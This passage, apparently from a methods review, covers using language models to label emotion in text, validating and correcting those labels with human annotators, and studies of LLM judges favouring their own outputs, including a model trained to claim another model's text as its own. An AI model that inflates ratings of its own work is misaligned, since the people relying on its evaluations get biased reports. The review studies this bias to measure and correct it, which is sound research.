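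The most striking evidence that the text itself differs comes from *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, in which Alsadhan had six models write tweets. They included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3, and each wrote 1,000 tweets for each of ten categories (eight emotions, plus irony and sarcasm). Alsadhan then trained BERT classifiers on human texts, on the machine-written tweets or on both, and tested them on each kind. These are the macro F1 scores:

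| Training texts | Tested on human texts | Tested on machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Machine | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The classifier trained on human texts did not do much better on machine texts than random guessing, which would score about 0.10 with ten equally common labels. Classifiers usually do worse on an unfamiliar dataset, but the drop here was 59 points, compared with roughly 9 to 16 in the tests by Piccolo and colleagues. Alsadhan concludes that models signal emotion with consistent cues that differ from the ones people use.

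Some of that loss probably comes from the prompt rather than from who wrote the texts. The prompt told the models not to name the emotion or use a direct synonym, and the human writers had no such restriction. The largest human dataset has the same six categories as *CARER* and probably contains the same tweets, many of which begin with "i feel" and a word for the feeling. A classifier can do well on such tweets by learning those words, but almost none of them appear in the machine texts. It might do just as badly on tweets by people who had followed the same rule.

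The human texts also came from several collections, with irony and sarcasm each in a separate one. A classifier can partly tell irony from fear by recognising the topics and the writers' typing habits in a collection, which would raise its score on human texts but not on machine texts.

The description of the data is also incomplete. The listed human datasets have no examples of disgust, trust or anticipation, yet the classifier trained on human texts scored 0.75 for disgust on GPT-4o's tweets, its best result for any category, so it must have had human examples of disgust from somewhere. Even a classifier that had never seen these three categories could average up to 0.70 across all ten, so their absence alone wouldn't explain a score of 0.18. The classifier's average on GPT-4o's tweets was only 0.14, which leaves an average of about 0.07 for the nine categories other than disgust. A general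 difference between human and machine style would not obviously explain why it did well on disgust and badly on joy, fear and anger.

Finally, the label on each machine text is the emotion that was requested, and Alsadhan doesn't report having people check these labels. Some of the classifier's apparent errors may therefore be correct readings of the text, and its 0.77 on machine texts may show only that a classifier can recover the requested emotion, as with the parcel notes.

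The experiment is good evidence that a classifier trained on existing human datasets can fail badly on generated text, but weaker evidence that models express emotion very differently from people. The last row of the table is the most useful for a developer. Alsadhan treats the combined training as a disappointment because it beat neither specialist. But the combined classifier handled both kinds of text and scored 4 to 6 points below the specialists, so the cues in the two kinds of text don't conflict much.

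The result also may not extend to prompted models, which don't learn from one collection of labelled tweets. GPT-4.1 matched readers better on its own rewrites than on the human originals. Machine text can be easier to classify even for a trained classifier. In a parallel experiment on personality traits in Arabic, a classifier that Alsadhan trained on human texts scored 0.45 on human texts and 0.54 on machine texts.

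The English human and machine texts differed greatly on the surface. A classifier trained to tell them apart reached an F1 of 0.97, and 0.92 without punctuation. After the paraphrasing tool QuillBot reworded the texts, the classifier caught 34% of the machine texts, down from 95%. If similar surface differences caused the emotion classifier's failure, paraphrasing should also improve its score on machine texts, but the study didn't test this.

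Methods that count words may be especially unreliable here. LIWC, which scores text using word lists, gave the human anger texts a tone of 1 and GPT-4o's a tone of 93, on a scale where high scores are positive. Alsadhan takes this as a lack of emotional realism, but GPT-4o, unable to name anger, may have turned to sarcasm. A tweet such as "Lovely, the train is cancelled again. My favourite way to start a Monday" (an invented example) is full of positive words, but few readers would think its writer was happy.

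### Is machine text less emotional?

Models may also express less emotion than people, or different emotions, when nobody asks for a particular one. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave about 23,000 tweets and Reddit comments on climate change to Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model wrote a reply to each post and, separately, a continuation in the role of the post's author. A DistilRoBERTa classifier then labelled the emotion in the originals and the new texts.

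Whatever emotion a Reddit comment expressed, more than half of Gemma's replies to it were labelled neutral. Its continuations kept more of the original emotion: 34% of angry comments and 38% of fearful ones led to continuations with the same label, though only 13% of sad ones did. Xu and colleagues conclude that models moderate negative emotion. But Gemma's continuations also turned many other emotions into anger, so the moderation was not universal.

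The neutral replies are less surprising than they seem, because someone who answers a furious post about a carbon tax need not be furious too. Xu and colleagues compared the replies with the original posts, not with people's replies to those posts. The continuations are a fairer comparison, since someone who wrote an angry post would probably have stayed angry while continuing it.

Both results depend on a classifier trained on human text. If it misses emotion in machine text and falls back on "neutral", the results would look much the same as if the models had written neutral text. The study also reports lower emotional intensity, but it measures intensity by the probability the classifier gives each emotion. A probability of 0.6 for anger instead of 0.9 may mean only that the classifier is less sure. Human labels for a sample of the texts would show whether the machine text is less emotional.

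Other evidence suggests that the size of the difference depends on what the models are writing. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) also used a DistilRoBERTa classifier and found that more than half of the articles were neutral, whether people or models wrote them. The models' articles were slightly more neutral than people's, and a similar share were angry. People already write news in a detached style, so the models had less room to be more neutral.

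*AI in Mental Health* (2025) measured emotion in eight chatbots' answers to questions about depression, anxiety and stress. The answers expressed considerable emotion, with optimism averaging 0.65 and fear 0.62, though the fear may come largely from the subject. Scores varied by model, with negative sentiment at 0.32 for GPT-4o mini and 0.16 for Gemini, so a classifier adapted to one model's text may need checking again on another's.

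Some differences could make machine text easier to label. Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, found that text from the models of the time often lacked humour and sarcasm, which are among the hardest things for any annotator to label. *DSIPA* (2026) detects machine authorship by rewriting a text in several styles and checking how much its sentiment changes, on the theory that machine-written text changes less.

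### Recognition, preference and familiarity

None of this requires a model to treat its own text specially. Most research on whether models do so has looked at quality ratings, in which a model scores answers, summaries or stories.

Self-recognition is the ability to pick out one's own text from text by others. Self-preference, meaning favouritism towards one's own text, can exist without it. A judge might simply score familiar text higher, and a model's own text is usually familiar to it. Familiarity in this sense means that the model finds the text probable, and researchers measure it with perplexity:

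perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and P is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. If a text has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token were one of four equally likely options. Text that is more familiar to the model has lower perplexity.

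If the bias depends on recognition, it should affect only text that the judge classifies as its own, and falsely naming the judge as the author should be able to trigger it. If the bias is towards familiar text, it should also favour text from similar models and conventional human prose, and the named author should make no difference.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, made the early case that models favour their own text because they recognise it. In tests on news summaries, they found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. Later that year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argued that models favour text that is familiar to them. They sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity, which is lower for more familiar text,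 and found that judges leaned towards the more familiar answer whether or not either answer was their own.

Familiarity doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared how judges treated their own and others' outputs among only the most familiar quarter of texts. On its measure, values above 1 indicate self-preference. The result was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. On the programming tasks, it was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own.

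That last figure is hard to interpret, because models tend to attribute good text to themselves. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models on four kinds of text. When a model had to pick out its own answer from a pair, its accuracy was closely related to how often it rated that answer as the better one (R² between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the kind of text). Models did very well when the other answer came from a much weaker model, and worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. A high rating may therefore lead a judge to identify an answer as its own, rather than the other way round.

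Most models were still estimated to do better than chance against rivals of equal ability, so some real recognition remained, but the result depends on the question asked. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models read texts by all ten and picked the author from a list. They were right about 10% to 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts.

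A model that recognises its own text strongly enough can come to prefer it. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to recognise its own text, and it then ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average in a separate test of quality. When they trained it to claim Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. A trained Llama model, however, mostly ranked its own answers lower than before. The experiment does not show that recognition causes preference in models used as judges without this training.

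A model judge can also favour machine text in general. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), people and one open model rated 100 human stories and 100 stories by five models, without knowing who wrote each one. People rated the two groups about equally on nine of eleven qualities and preferred the machine stories on the other two. The model judge gave the machine stories significantly higher scores on all eleven. It also tended to give higher scores to stories with lower perplexity, as we would expect if models favour text that is familiar to them.

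Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but they used a single judge to score stories by five different models, so their results can't distinguish a preference for its own text from a preference for machine text. The judge also differed less from people than the significance tests suggest. For overall creativity, the judge put machine stories ahead by 0.10 points and people put them ahead by 0.11, but only the judge's gap was significant because people's ratings varied much more. The judge and people did differ on novelty, with gaps of 0.70 and 0.15 respectively.

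### How much self-preference is left after controls

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may be biased, or it may just be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. It got the question wrong in the first place, after all. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these possibilities by replacing the judge's poor answer with another model's poor answer to the same question:

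self-preference = P(judge chooses its own poor answer) − P(judge chooses another model's poor answer)

In both cases the alternative is the same better answer. If a judge chooses its own poor answer 40% of the time and another model's poor answer 35% of the time, only 5 points can be self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. The results varied a great deal, as these three show:

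| Judge and task | Chose its own poor answer | Self-preference after the control |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, multiple-choice questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The GPT-4 result comes from a repeat of the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own poor summary than another model's, the reverse of self-preference. This result is based on only 104 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which ones were poor. But Qwen2.5 72B still showed a substantial bias towards its own answers on questions with definite right answers, so self-preference is real for some judges and tasks.

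If a model mislabels the emotion in 30% of its own texts, we can't tell whether it favours them without knowing how often it mislabels equally difficult texts by other writers.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a factor by having models choose from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients. All ten then rated every selection from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made it. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

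The researchers therefore estimated how judging its own selections affected a model's scores, adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections. The estimate was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 after they dropped two that gave almost everything the same score. The result depends on those two judges, although a different analysis that kept all ten also found no significant self-preference.

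Chae and colleagues treat this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since each model had recognisable habits of selection and should have found its own choices the most familiar. Their argument is hard to extend to ordinary prose, where familiarity also comes from wording and rhythm, because every selection in this experiment used the same ready-made sentences.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

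Stated authorship had a clearer effect. Chae and colleagues showed the judges selections of matched quality and described each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Describing a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points on average, while its true source made almost no difference. Most judges both raised scores for work described as their own and lowered scores for work described as another model's. When the test was repeated with research proposals, the "own" description raised ratings of novelty but lowered ratings of feasibility, so it doesn't simply make judges more generous.

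The name attached to a text has a smaller and less predictable effect. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to mark the writing in four of the author's own documents from 0 to 10, and changed only the filename. A filename naming the judge's own family instead of a rival changed the mark by no more than 0.1 points on average. For Claude, the effect varied widely between documents. Its own name raised the mark for a sample exam answer by 0.75 points and lowered the mark for a book extract by 0.56. A test with only one or two texts could therefore have found that Claude favours its own name or that it marks it down.

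In a second study, the same three models wrote 90 texts and marked all of them. Popov predicted each judge's marks for its own family's texts from its strictness on other texts and the other judges' marks for the same texts. With a neutral filename, GPT marked its own texts 0.34 points above the prediction and Gemini 0.55 above, while Claude marked its own 0.28 below. Adding the judge's name to its own text had a smaller effect, from 0.02 points for GPT and Claude to 0.16 for Gemini.

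These results agree with those of Chae and colleagues if the bias comes mainly from the writing. With real prose, two of the three judges favoured their own texts even when no author was named, while with ready-made sentences there was little or no sign of this. Whether this preference counts as bias depends partly on the definition, since Gemini may give high marks to a certain kind of sentence, whoever wrote it, and also write that kind itself. No human readers marked the texts, so the study can't show which judge's marks are closest to theirs.

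### A direct test for emotion labels

All of these experiments concern quality, so they apply to emotion labels only by analogy. The analogy is closest when one label is flattering. A developer who asks a model whether its own replies are "warm" or "calm" is in effect asking it to rate them, and a model that rates its own prose highly may well apply these labels too readily. Self-preference has no obvious counterpart when the choice is between anger and sadness, since neither label is better. A model might still interpret its own phrasing differently from another writer's, but self-preference does not predict which label it would choose.

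A direct test would cross several writers with several labellers, as Popov did for writing quality. There seems to be no published study of this kind on emotion or sentiment labels. Three models would each write texts for the same list of emotions, human readers would label every text without knowing its source, and all three models would then label all the texts. These invented figures show the percentage of labels that match the readers':

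| Labeller | A's texts | B's texts | C's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 66 | 70 |
| Model B | 78 | 72 | 68 |
| Model C | 76 | 62 | 61 |

Model A has no special advantage on its own texts. It scores 80% on them, against 66% on B's and 70% on C's, but A's texts are easier for every model. Model C scores 14 points higher on A's texts than on B's, and if the same difference applies to A, its expected score on its own texts is 66 + 14 = 80%, which matches its actual score.

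Model B scores 72 on its own texts, 8 points higher than expected given their difficulty. It scores 78 on A's texts, and C scores 14 points lower on B's texts than on A's, so B's expected score on its own texts is 78 − 14 = 64. By the same reasoning, C should score 66 on its own texts, but it scores 5 points lower. Testing only whether each model labels its own texts better than other texts would have flagged A but not B.

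The test would need many texts. With 200 texts per writer and accuracy around 70%, the margin of error on the estimated advantage could be as large as 10 points, more than any effect in the table. With 1,000 texts per writer, it would be at most about 4.5 points.

Labellers that are equally accurate can make different systematic errors, so the researchers should also compare how often each labeller uses each label with how often the readers do.

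Two additions would help to explain any advantage. The researchers could tell the labeller that it wrote a text, that another model wrote it, or nothing about its origin. This would separate the effect of the text from that of what the labeller was told about its author. They could also have a fourth model paraphrase the texts, and have readers label the new versions in case the emotion changed. If the advantage disappeared after paraphrasing, that would suggest the wording had caused it, but the researchers still wouldn't know whether the labeller had recognised the wording as its own or merely found it familiar.

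Adding texts written by people would also test whether the texts themselves make the labels unreliable. If all three models did worse on machine texts than on human ones, the texts would be the more likely cause. For a fair comparison, the people would need the same writing instructions as the models, including any ban on naming the emotion. With 1,000 texts from each of the three models, 1,000 from people and five readers per text, the study would need 20,000 human labels, which may be one reason why nobody seems to have done it.

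## Checking and correcting model labels with human ones

Few projects can pay for 20,000 human labels, but a few hundred, which many can afford, are often enough to measure how well a model labels one collection of texts and to correct the totals it produces.

### Choosing a validation sample

A validation sample is a set of texts that people label to check a model's labels. It should be a random sample of the texts under study. Suppose a charity wants to know how many of the 10,000 posts on its support forum are angry. A good score on GoEmotions is little evidence that the model labels those posts accurately, and so is a good score on posts that a staff member picked as clear examples.

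The annotators should work without seeing the model's answers, because people may accept a label they would not have chosen themselves. Having at least three people label each text also helps. With only one, a researcher can't tell whether the model disagrees with that person more than another person would.

Sample size matters most for rare categories. If 5% of posts are angry, a random sample of 500 will contain about 25 angry ones. A model that finds 20 of them has a measured recall of 80%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Narrowing that to 5 points would take around 250 angry posts, or about 5,000 posts in all.

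Sampling more heavily from the posts that the model labelled angry reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision. The earlier labeller reported 13.5% anger when the true figure was 5%. If people label 250 posts chosen at random from those it labelled angry and 250 from the rest, the margin of error on the share of angry posts is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for a simple random sample of 500. The researcher must then weight the two groups by their real sizes, because otherwise about 15% of the posts would appear to be angry.

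A researcher who tries ten prompts and keeps the one that scores best should test it again on new texts. Its first score will usually be a little too high, because luck partly determines which prompt scores best.

### Can a model take an annotator's place?

An accuracy of 70% may be poor on one task and excellent on another, depending on how often people agree. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that compares a model with the people it might replace. It needs at least three annotators and usually between 50 and 100 randomly chosen texts:

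1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each text, count how many of the remaining annotators chose the same label as the model, and how many chose the same label as the person left out.
3. Work out how often the model did at least as well as that person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model.
4. Use a statistical test to decide whether the model's figure is high enough, after an allowance for its lower cost.
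5. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three readers label a post "annoyance", "annoyance" and "amusement", and the model labels it "annoyance". When the third reader is left out, the model does better because it matches both of the other readers and the third reader matches neither. When the first reader is left out, the model and that reader each match one of the other two, so they tie, and the tie counts for both sides.

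The allowance, ε, lets a model pass without being as good as a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. If a crowd worker did at least as well as the model on 80% of texts, the share on which the model did at least as well as the crowd worker would have to be significantly above 70%. The larger allowance for experts makes sense because they cost more, but it lets a model fall further short of experts than of crowd workers.

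Whether a model passes can depend on the choice of ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models on ten datasets, nearly every model passed with ε above 0.3 and nearly every model failed with ε below 0.05. Any report that a model passed should therefore include the value of ε.

GPT-4o beat nine of the ten crowd workers who had marked the sentiment towards food, service, noise and ambience in restaurant reviews. Models did worse at judging emotional support. Experts had answered ten questions about replies to queer teenagers, such as how sensitive each reply was, and all six models failed on four of them. The difficult questions often called for emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

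A model that never reports a rare emotion, such as grief, could still pass this test when the labels are yes or no. In one of the datasets, 89% of the summaries had the top score for consistency, and a program that always gave the top score would have passed. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to texts whose majority label is rare, but a sample of 100 random comments may contain no grief.

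The original test is also hard to use on crowd work, where each person may label only a few texts. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a version that doesn't require a record of who gave which label. It draws texts at random, picks three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one label in each set of three with the model's and recalculates alpha. The model passes if, in at least 95% of 300 repeats, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement. For example, if alpha among people is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so alpha must stay above 0.34 when the model's labels are included.

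Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With their standard prompt, 71 of the 201 model-dataset pairs passed. All 11 text models passed on restaurant sentiment, including the very small Llama 3.2 3B. Adding a model to the panel made it more consistent, raising alpha from 0.72 among people to between 0.77 and 0.79. On four datasets, no model passed, and the result depended more on the task than on the model.

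The number of passes rose to 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best result from up to five prompting methods. Some of that increase is probably luck, since a model with five attempts has more chances to pass.

About 100 texts were often enough for a model to pass the test. This figure comes only from models that passed with 300 texts, so a model close to the threshold may need more. In simulations, where the right answers were known, 88% of the models that were better than people passed the test with 100 texts, and 98% passed with 200.

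Passing the test means little when the human annotators hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when alpha among the annotators was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Agreement in GoEmotions was 0.19 for annoyance and 0.10 for grief, so a researcher would learn very little from testing a model on those two labels.

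A model can also pass against a whole pool of annotators while matching some of them poorly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the full pool, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. With 13 tests, a model is more likely to fail at least one by chance, but the other three models all failed in the same group, the Latinx annotators.

Neither test checks whether the model's totals are right. Suppose that 30 of every 100 posts are angry. Each person misses 6 of them and wrongly marks 6 calm posts as angry, so each person still counts 30. A model finds all 30 but also marks 10 calm posts as angry, so it counts 40. If everyone's mistakes are independent, the model agrees with each person on about 80% of posts, slightly more often than two people agree with each other. With a large enough sample, the model should pass despite overcounting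 anger. A project that plans to publish percentages therefore needs to correct them even if its model passes.

### Expert agreement as a benchmark

The people in a replacement test may not be very good at the task themselves. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses agreement among experts as its benchmark. The study used 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three models rated the support on 21 questions from four published or new sets of guidelines.

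This table shows agreement on some of the questions, measured by weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences on a scale more than small ones. The model is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Question about the supporter | Between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the other person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gave practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
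| Validated the other person's emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Dismissed the other person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

(The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but its detailed results give 0.33.)

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models come close to experts and are more reliable than crowd workers. The comparison slightly favors Gemini, because the second column uses the median rating of all three experts, which is easier to match than one expert's rating. The crowd workers had the same advantage but did much worse.

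The median also doesn't show that Gemini was poor at recognising when a supporter dismissed someone's emotions. This is one of the main things a company would want to catch if it used a model to monitor a support service. Experts agreed with each other moderately well on that question, so its difficulty doesn't fully explain the result.

The study illustrates why F1 can mislead on rating scales. Experts averaged an F1 of 64% on questions with three possible answers and 32% on questions with seven. Seven options give more ways to miss the exact rating, and when the correct rating is 6, F1 treats a 5 as no better than a 1. The lower F1 doesn't mean the experts were half as good at the seven-point questions, since weighted kappa was no lower on them.

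Expert agreement is a sensible benchmark only if the experts are judging what the researcher wants to measure. For six of the questions, the people who had received the support also rated it. Their ratings agreed better with the crowd's (a median kappa of 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowd workers may both have been too generous, which would make their ratings look alike. But if a researcher wants to know whether people felt understood, expert ratings may be the wrong benchmark for a model.

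A model may label badly because the question is hard or because the model is weak. To tell which, Xu, Khatri and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, recommend having two new people label a sample from the same instructions. If they make many of the same kinds of mistake as the model, the task is probably ambiguous. The paper also separates near misses on a scale from errors of two or more points, which do more damage to later analysis.

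Their formula for dividing up the errors is less convincing than the general idea:

errors due to the task = model's error rate × people's error rate / (people's error rate + model's error rate)

If the model and the new annotators are each wrong on 20% of texts, the formula attributes 10 percentage points of the model's errors to the task and 10 to the model, even though the model did no worse than people. The formula also doesn't account for whether they were wrong about the same texts. A direct comparison of the two error rates, along with a review of the texts both got wrong, would be easier to interpret.

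### Correcting the totals

A validation sample can also correct a model's totals. Two methods, prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) and design-based supervised learning (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), rest on the same idea:

corrected share = model's share in all texts + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Here a label is 1 if the post is angry and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a model finds anger in 30% of 10,000 posts. People then label a separate random sample of 500, which the model labels too:

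| | Model: angry | Model: not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: angry | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| People: not angry | 50 | 340 | 390 |
| Total | 150 | 350 | 500 |

The model wrongly labelled 50 posts as angry (10% of the sample) and missed 10 angry posts (2%). The human label minus the model's is −1 for each of the 50 wrongly labelled posts, +1 for each of the 10 missed ones and 0 for the rest, which averages −0.08. The corrected share of angry posts is therefore 30% − 8% = 22%.

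The margin of error has two parts, one for the sample and one for the larger collection:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 500 + variance of the model's labels / 10,000)

The variance of the differences is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136, and the variance of the model's labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This gives a corrected estimate of 22%, plus or minus about 3.1 points. The model's labels alone would have given 30% plus or minus 0.9, a narrower range but too high by an estimated 8 points.

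The 500 human labels alone would also have given 22%, but with a margin of 3.6 points. Adding the model's labels reduces the margin to 3.1 points because they help correct for an untypical sample. If the sample had happened to contain fewer angry posts, the model might have found 27% in it and people 19%. The human labels alone would then have given 19%, but the corrected estimate would still have been 30% − 8% = 22%. Reducing the margin this much with human labels alone would take about 190 more of them, so the gain is useful but not large.

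Adding more model labels would barely reduce the margin of error. Even with a million posts, it would be about 3.0 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 posts that people labelled. Raising the human sample to 2,000 would cut the margin to about 1.7 points. Stolwijk and colleagues warn that the two corrections work only for small to medium-sized samples. The arithmetic is still valid for very large collections, but the corrected figure will be far less precise than the size of the collection suggests.

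The correction can even make an estimate worse. For the labeller that reported 13.5% anger instead of 5%, the same procedure gives a margin of 2.8 points, whereas 500 human labels alone give 1.9. When a category is rare, human labels vary little from post to post, and a model that is wrong on one post in ten adds more noise than it removes. A later version of prediction-powered inference, PPI++ (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), avoids this by giving the model's labels a weight, λ:

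corrected share = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in all texts − model's share in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original correction, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the model's labels. The best value depends on how closely the model's labels follow people's, and the researcher can estimate that value from the sample. In the rare-anger example, the margin falls to about 1.7 points, slightly smaller than with human labels alone. In the main example, it falls from 3.1 points to about 2.6.

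Design-based supervised learning applies the correction to each text, so that a researcher can use the results to compare groups or follow a trend. Texts that nobody has checked keep the model's label. For the others,

corrected label = model label + (human label − model label) / probability of being chosen for checking

If people check 500 posts chosen at random from 10,000, each post has a 0.05 probability of being checked. A checked post that the model labeled angry (1) but people labeled calm (0) gets a corrected label of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05 = −19. This makes no sense as a label for one post, but it corrects for that post's mistake and the 19 similar mistakes that nobody checked, so the average over all posts is right apart from sampling error.

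This could have helped with the YouTube comments, where satire was linked to more rational replies in every model's labels but not significantly in the human ones. But comparing groups takes more human labels than estimating a single total. If the 10,000 posts fall into two equal groups and people check 250 from each, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, assuming the same error rates as in the main example, so a smaller difference could easily be chance.

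The correction brings totals into line with the human labels, so it can't fix a fault in those labels. If human annotators miss sarcasm, the corrected share will contain the same error. The correction also leaves individual labels unchanged, so it doesn't help a company find particular angry customers. Because it depends on the model's current mistakes, a new model, a new prompt or a change in what people write about requires a new sample of human labels.

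### Dividing the work between people and a model

People can also use a model's labels while they annotate. Niu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with GPT-4 on GoEmotions comments.

The first narrows the list of emotions before people see it. For each comment, GPT-4 went through 30 labels and marked every emotion that might be present, with instructions to answer "yes" if in doubt. Annotators then chose from that shorter list. The shorter list left out over 70% of the options but kept about 90% of the labels that a separate group of people had chosen from the full list. Annotators took 17.4 seconds per comment with the shorter list and 25.0 with the full list. They felt restricted by their options on 14% of comments with the shorter list and 12% with the full list.

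This trade-off seems worthwhile for many projects, but the missing 10% could matter. Annotators can't choose an emotion that GPT-4 has removed, and if GPT-4 tends to remove the same emotion, all their labels will have the same gap. Agreement between annotators can't reveal this. It was higher with the filtered list (a Jaccard index of 0.28, against 0.20 with the full list), but shorter lists tend to raise agreement. To check for the gap, researchers could show annotators the full list for a random tenth of the comments and record any chosen emotions that the filter would have removed.

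The second method filters comments that people have already labelled. Niu and colleagues dropped every comment for which GPT-4's labels and the human labels had nothing in common. This cut the training set from 42,287 comments to 16,592. They then trained BERT and the smaller DistilBERT on the full set, on the filtered set, and on a random set of the same size as the filtered one. These are the scores on test comments with the original human labels:

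| Training set | BERT, F1 | BERT, average recall | DistilBERT, F1 | DistilBERT, average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.472 | 0.465 | 0.434 | 0.401 |
| Filtered | 0.442 | 0.499 | 0.436 | 0.472 |
| Random, same size | 0.442 | 0.421 | 0.427 | 0.396 |

The results in Niu and colleagues' table are more mixed than their conclusion that the filtered set generally produces better models from much less data. Filtering raised average recall for both models, but BERT's F1 fell to exactly the level of the random set, and DistilBERT's barely changed. The filtered set was clearly better on both measures only when they removed the same kind of comment from the test set. That test favours the filtered training set, because both sets contain only comments on which GPT-4 and people at least partly agreed.

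It is also unlikely that 61% of the comments were mislabelled. Many were probably ambiguous, and deleting them leaves easier comments on which GPT-4 at least partly agrees with people. It would be safer to send the flagged comments to new annotators, who could correct real mistakes and leave defensible labels alone.

Showing annotators the model's labels saves time too, but it can pull their judgements towards the model's, an effect called anchoring. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, tried this with Polish texts such as news and product reviews. DeepSeek-V3 had marked each text for 24 qualities, including emotions such as "sad" and the three polarity labels. Two annotators first checked and corrected its answers on 40 texts, and their agreement with each other and with the model was between 70% and 80%. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers,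 agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer. The researchers therefore let the annotators see the model's labels for the next 160 texts.

The small drop is mildly reassuring, but two annotators and a few dozen texts are too few to rule out a substantial effect. Final agreement, on a measure equivalent to F1, was about 0.81 between the model and each annotator and 0.79 between the annotators. These figures may all be too high because the annotators saw the model's labels for most of the texts, and two people who start from the same suggestions will tend to agree with each other as well as with the model.

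Anchoring does the most harm in a validation sample. Suppose that in the example of the 500 posts, annotators see the model's labels and fail to correct half of its mistakes. They find 25 false alarms instead of 50 and 5 misses instead of 10. The corrected share becomes 26% instead of 22%, and the margin shrinks to 2.3 points, so the estimate looks more precise even though its range excludes the correct figure of 22%. Annotators producing training data in bulk can reasonably be shown the model's labels, provided that other people label the validation sample without seeing them.

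### Testing a model trained on another model's labels

A large model may be too expensive to run on millions of texts. One solution is distillation, in which the large model (the teacher) labels a few thousand texts and a smaller, cheaper model (the student) learns from them. Researchers often test the student on texts held out from training, but if the teacher labelled those texts too, the test measures how well the student imitates the teacher. As with self-annotation, high agreement then means only that the student's labels are about as accurate as the teacher's.

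Suslov and Hashimoto (2026), in *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model*, ran both kinds of test. They had Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, rate the sentiment of 10,889 sentences from different novels on a scale from 1 to 10. They trained five sizes of BERT on most of these ratings and tested them on the rest. They then tested the same BERT models on 1,923 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* that two people had rated. The first three columns of figures show the average error in points. The last shows Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two sets of ratings agree on the order of the sentences.

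| Model | Error against Gemma's ratings | Error against people's ratings | The same, emotional sentences only | Order compared with people's |
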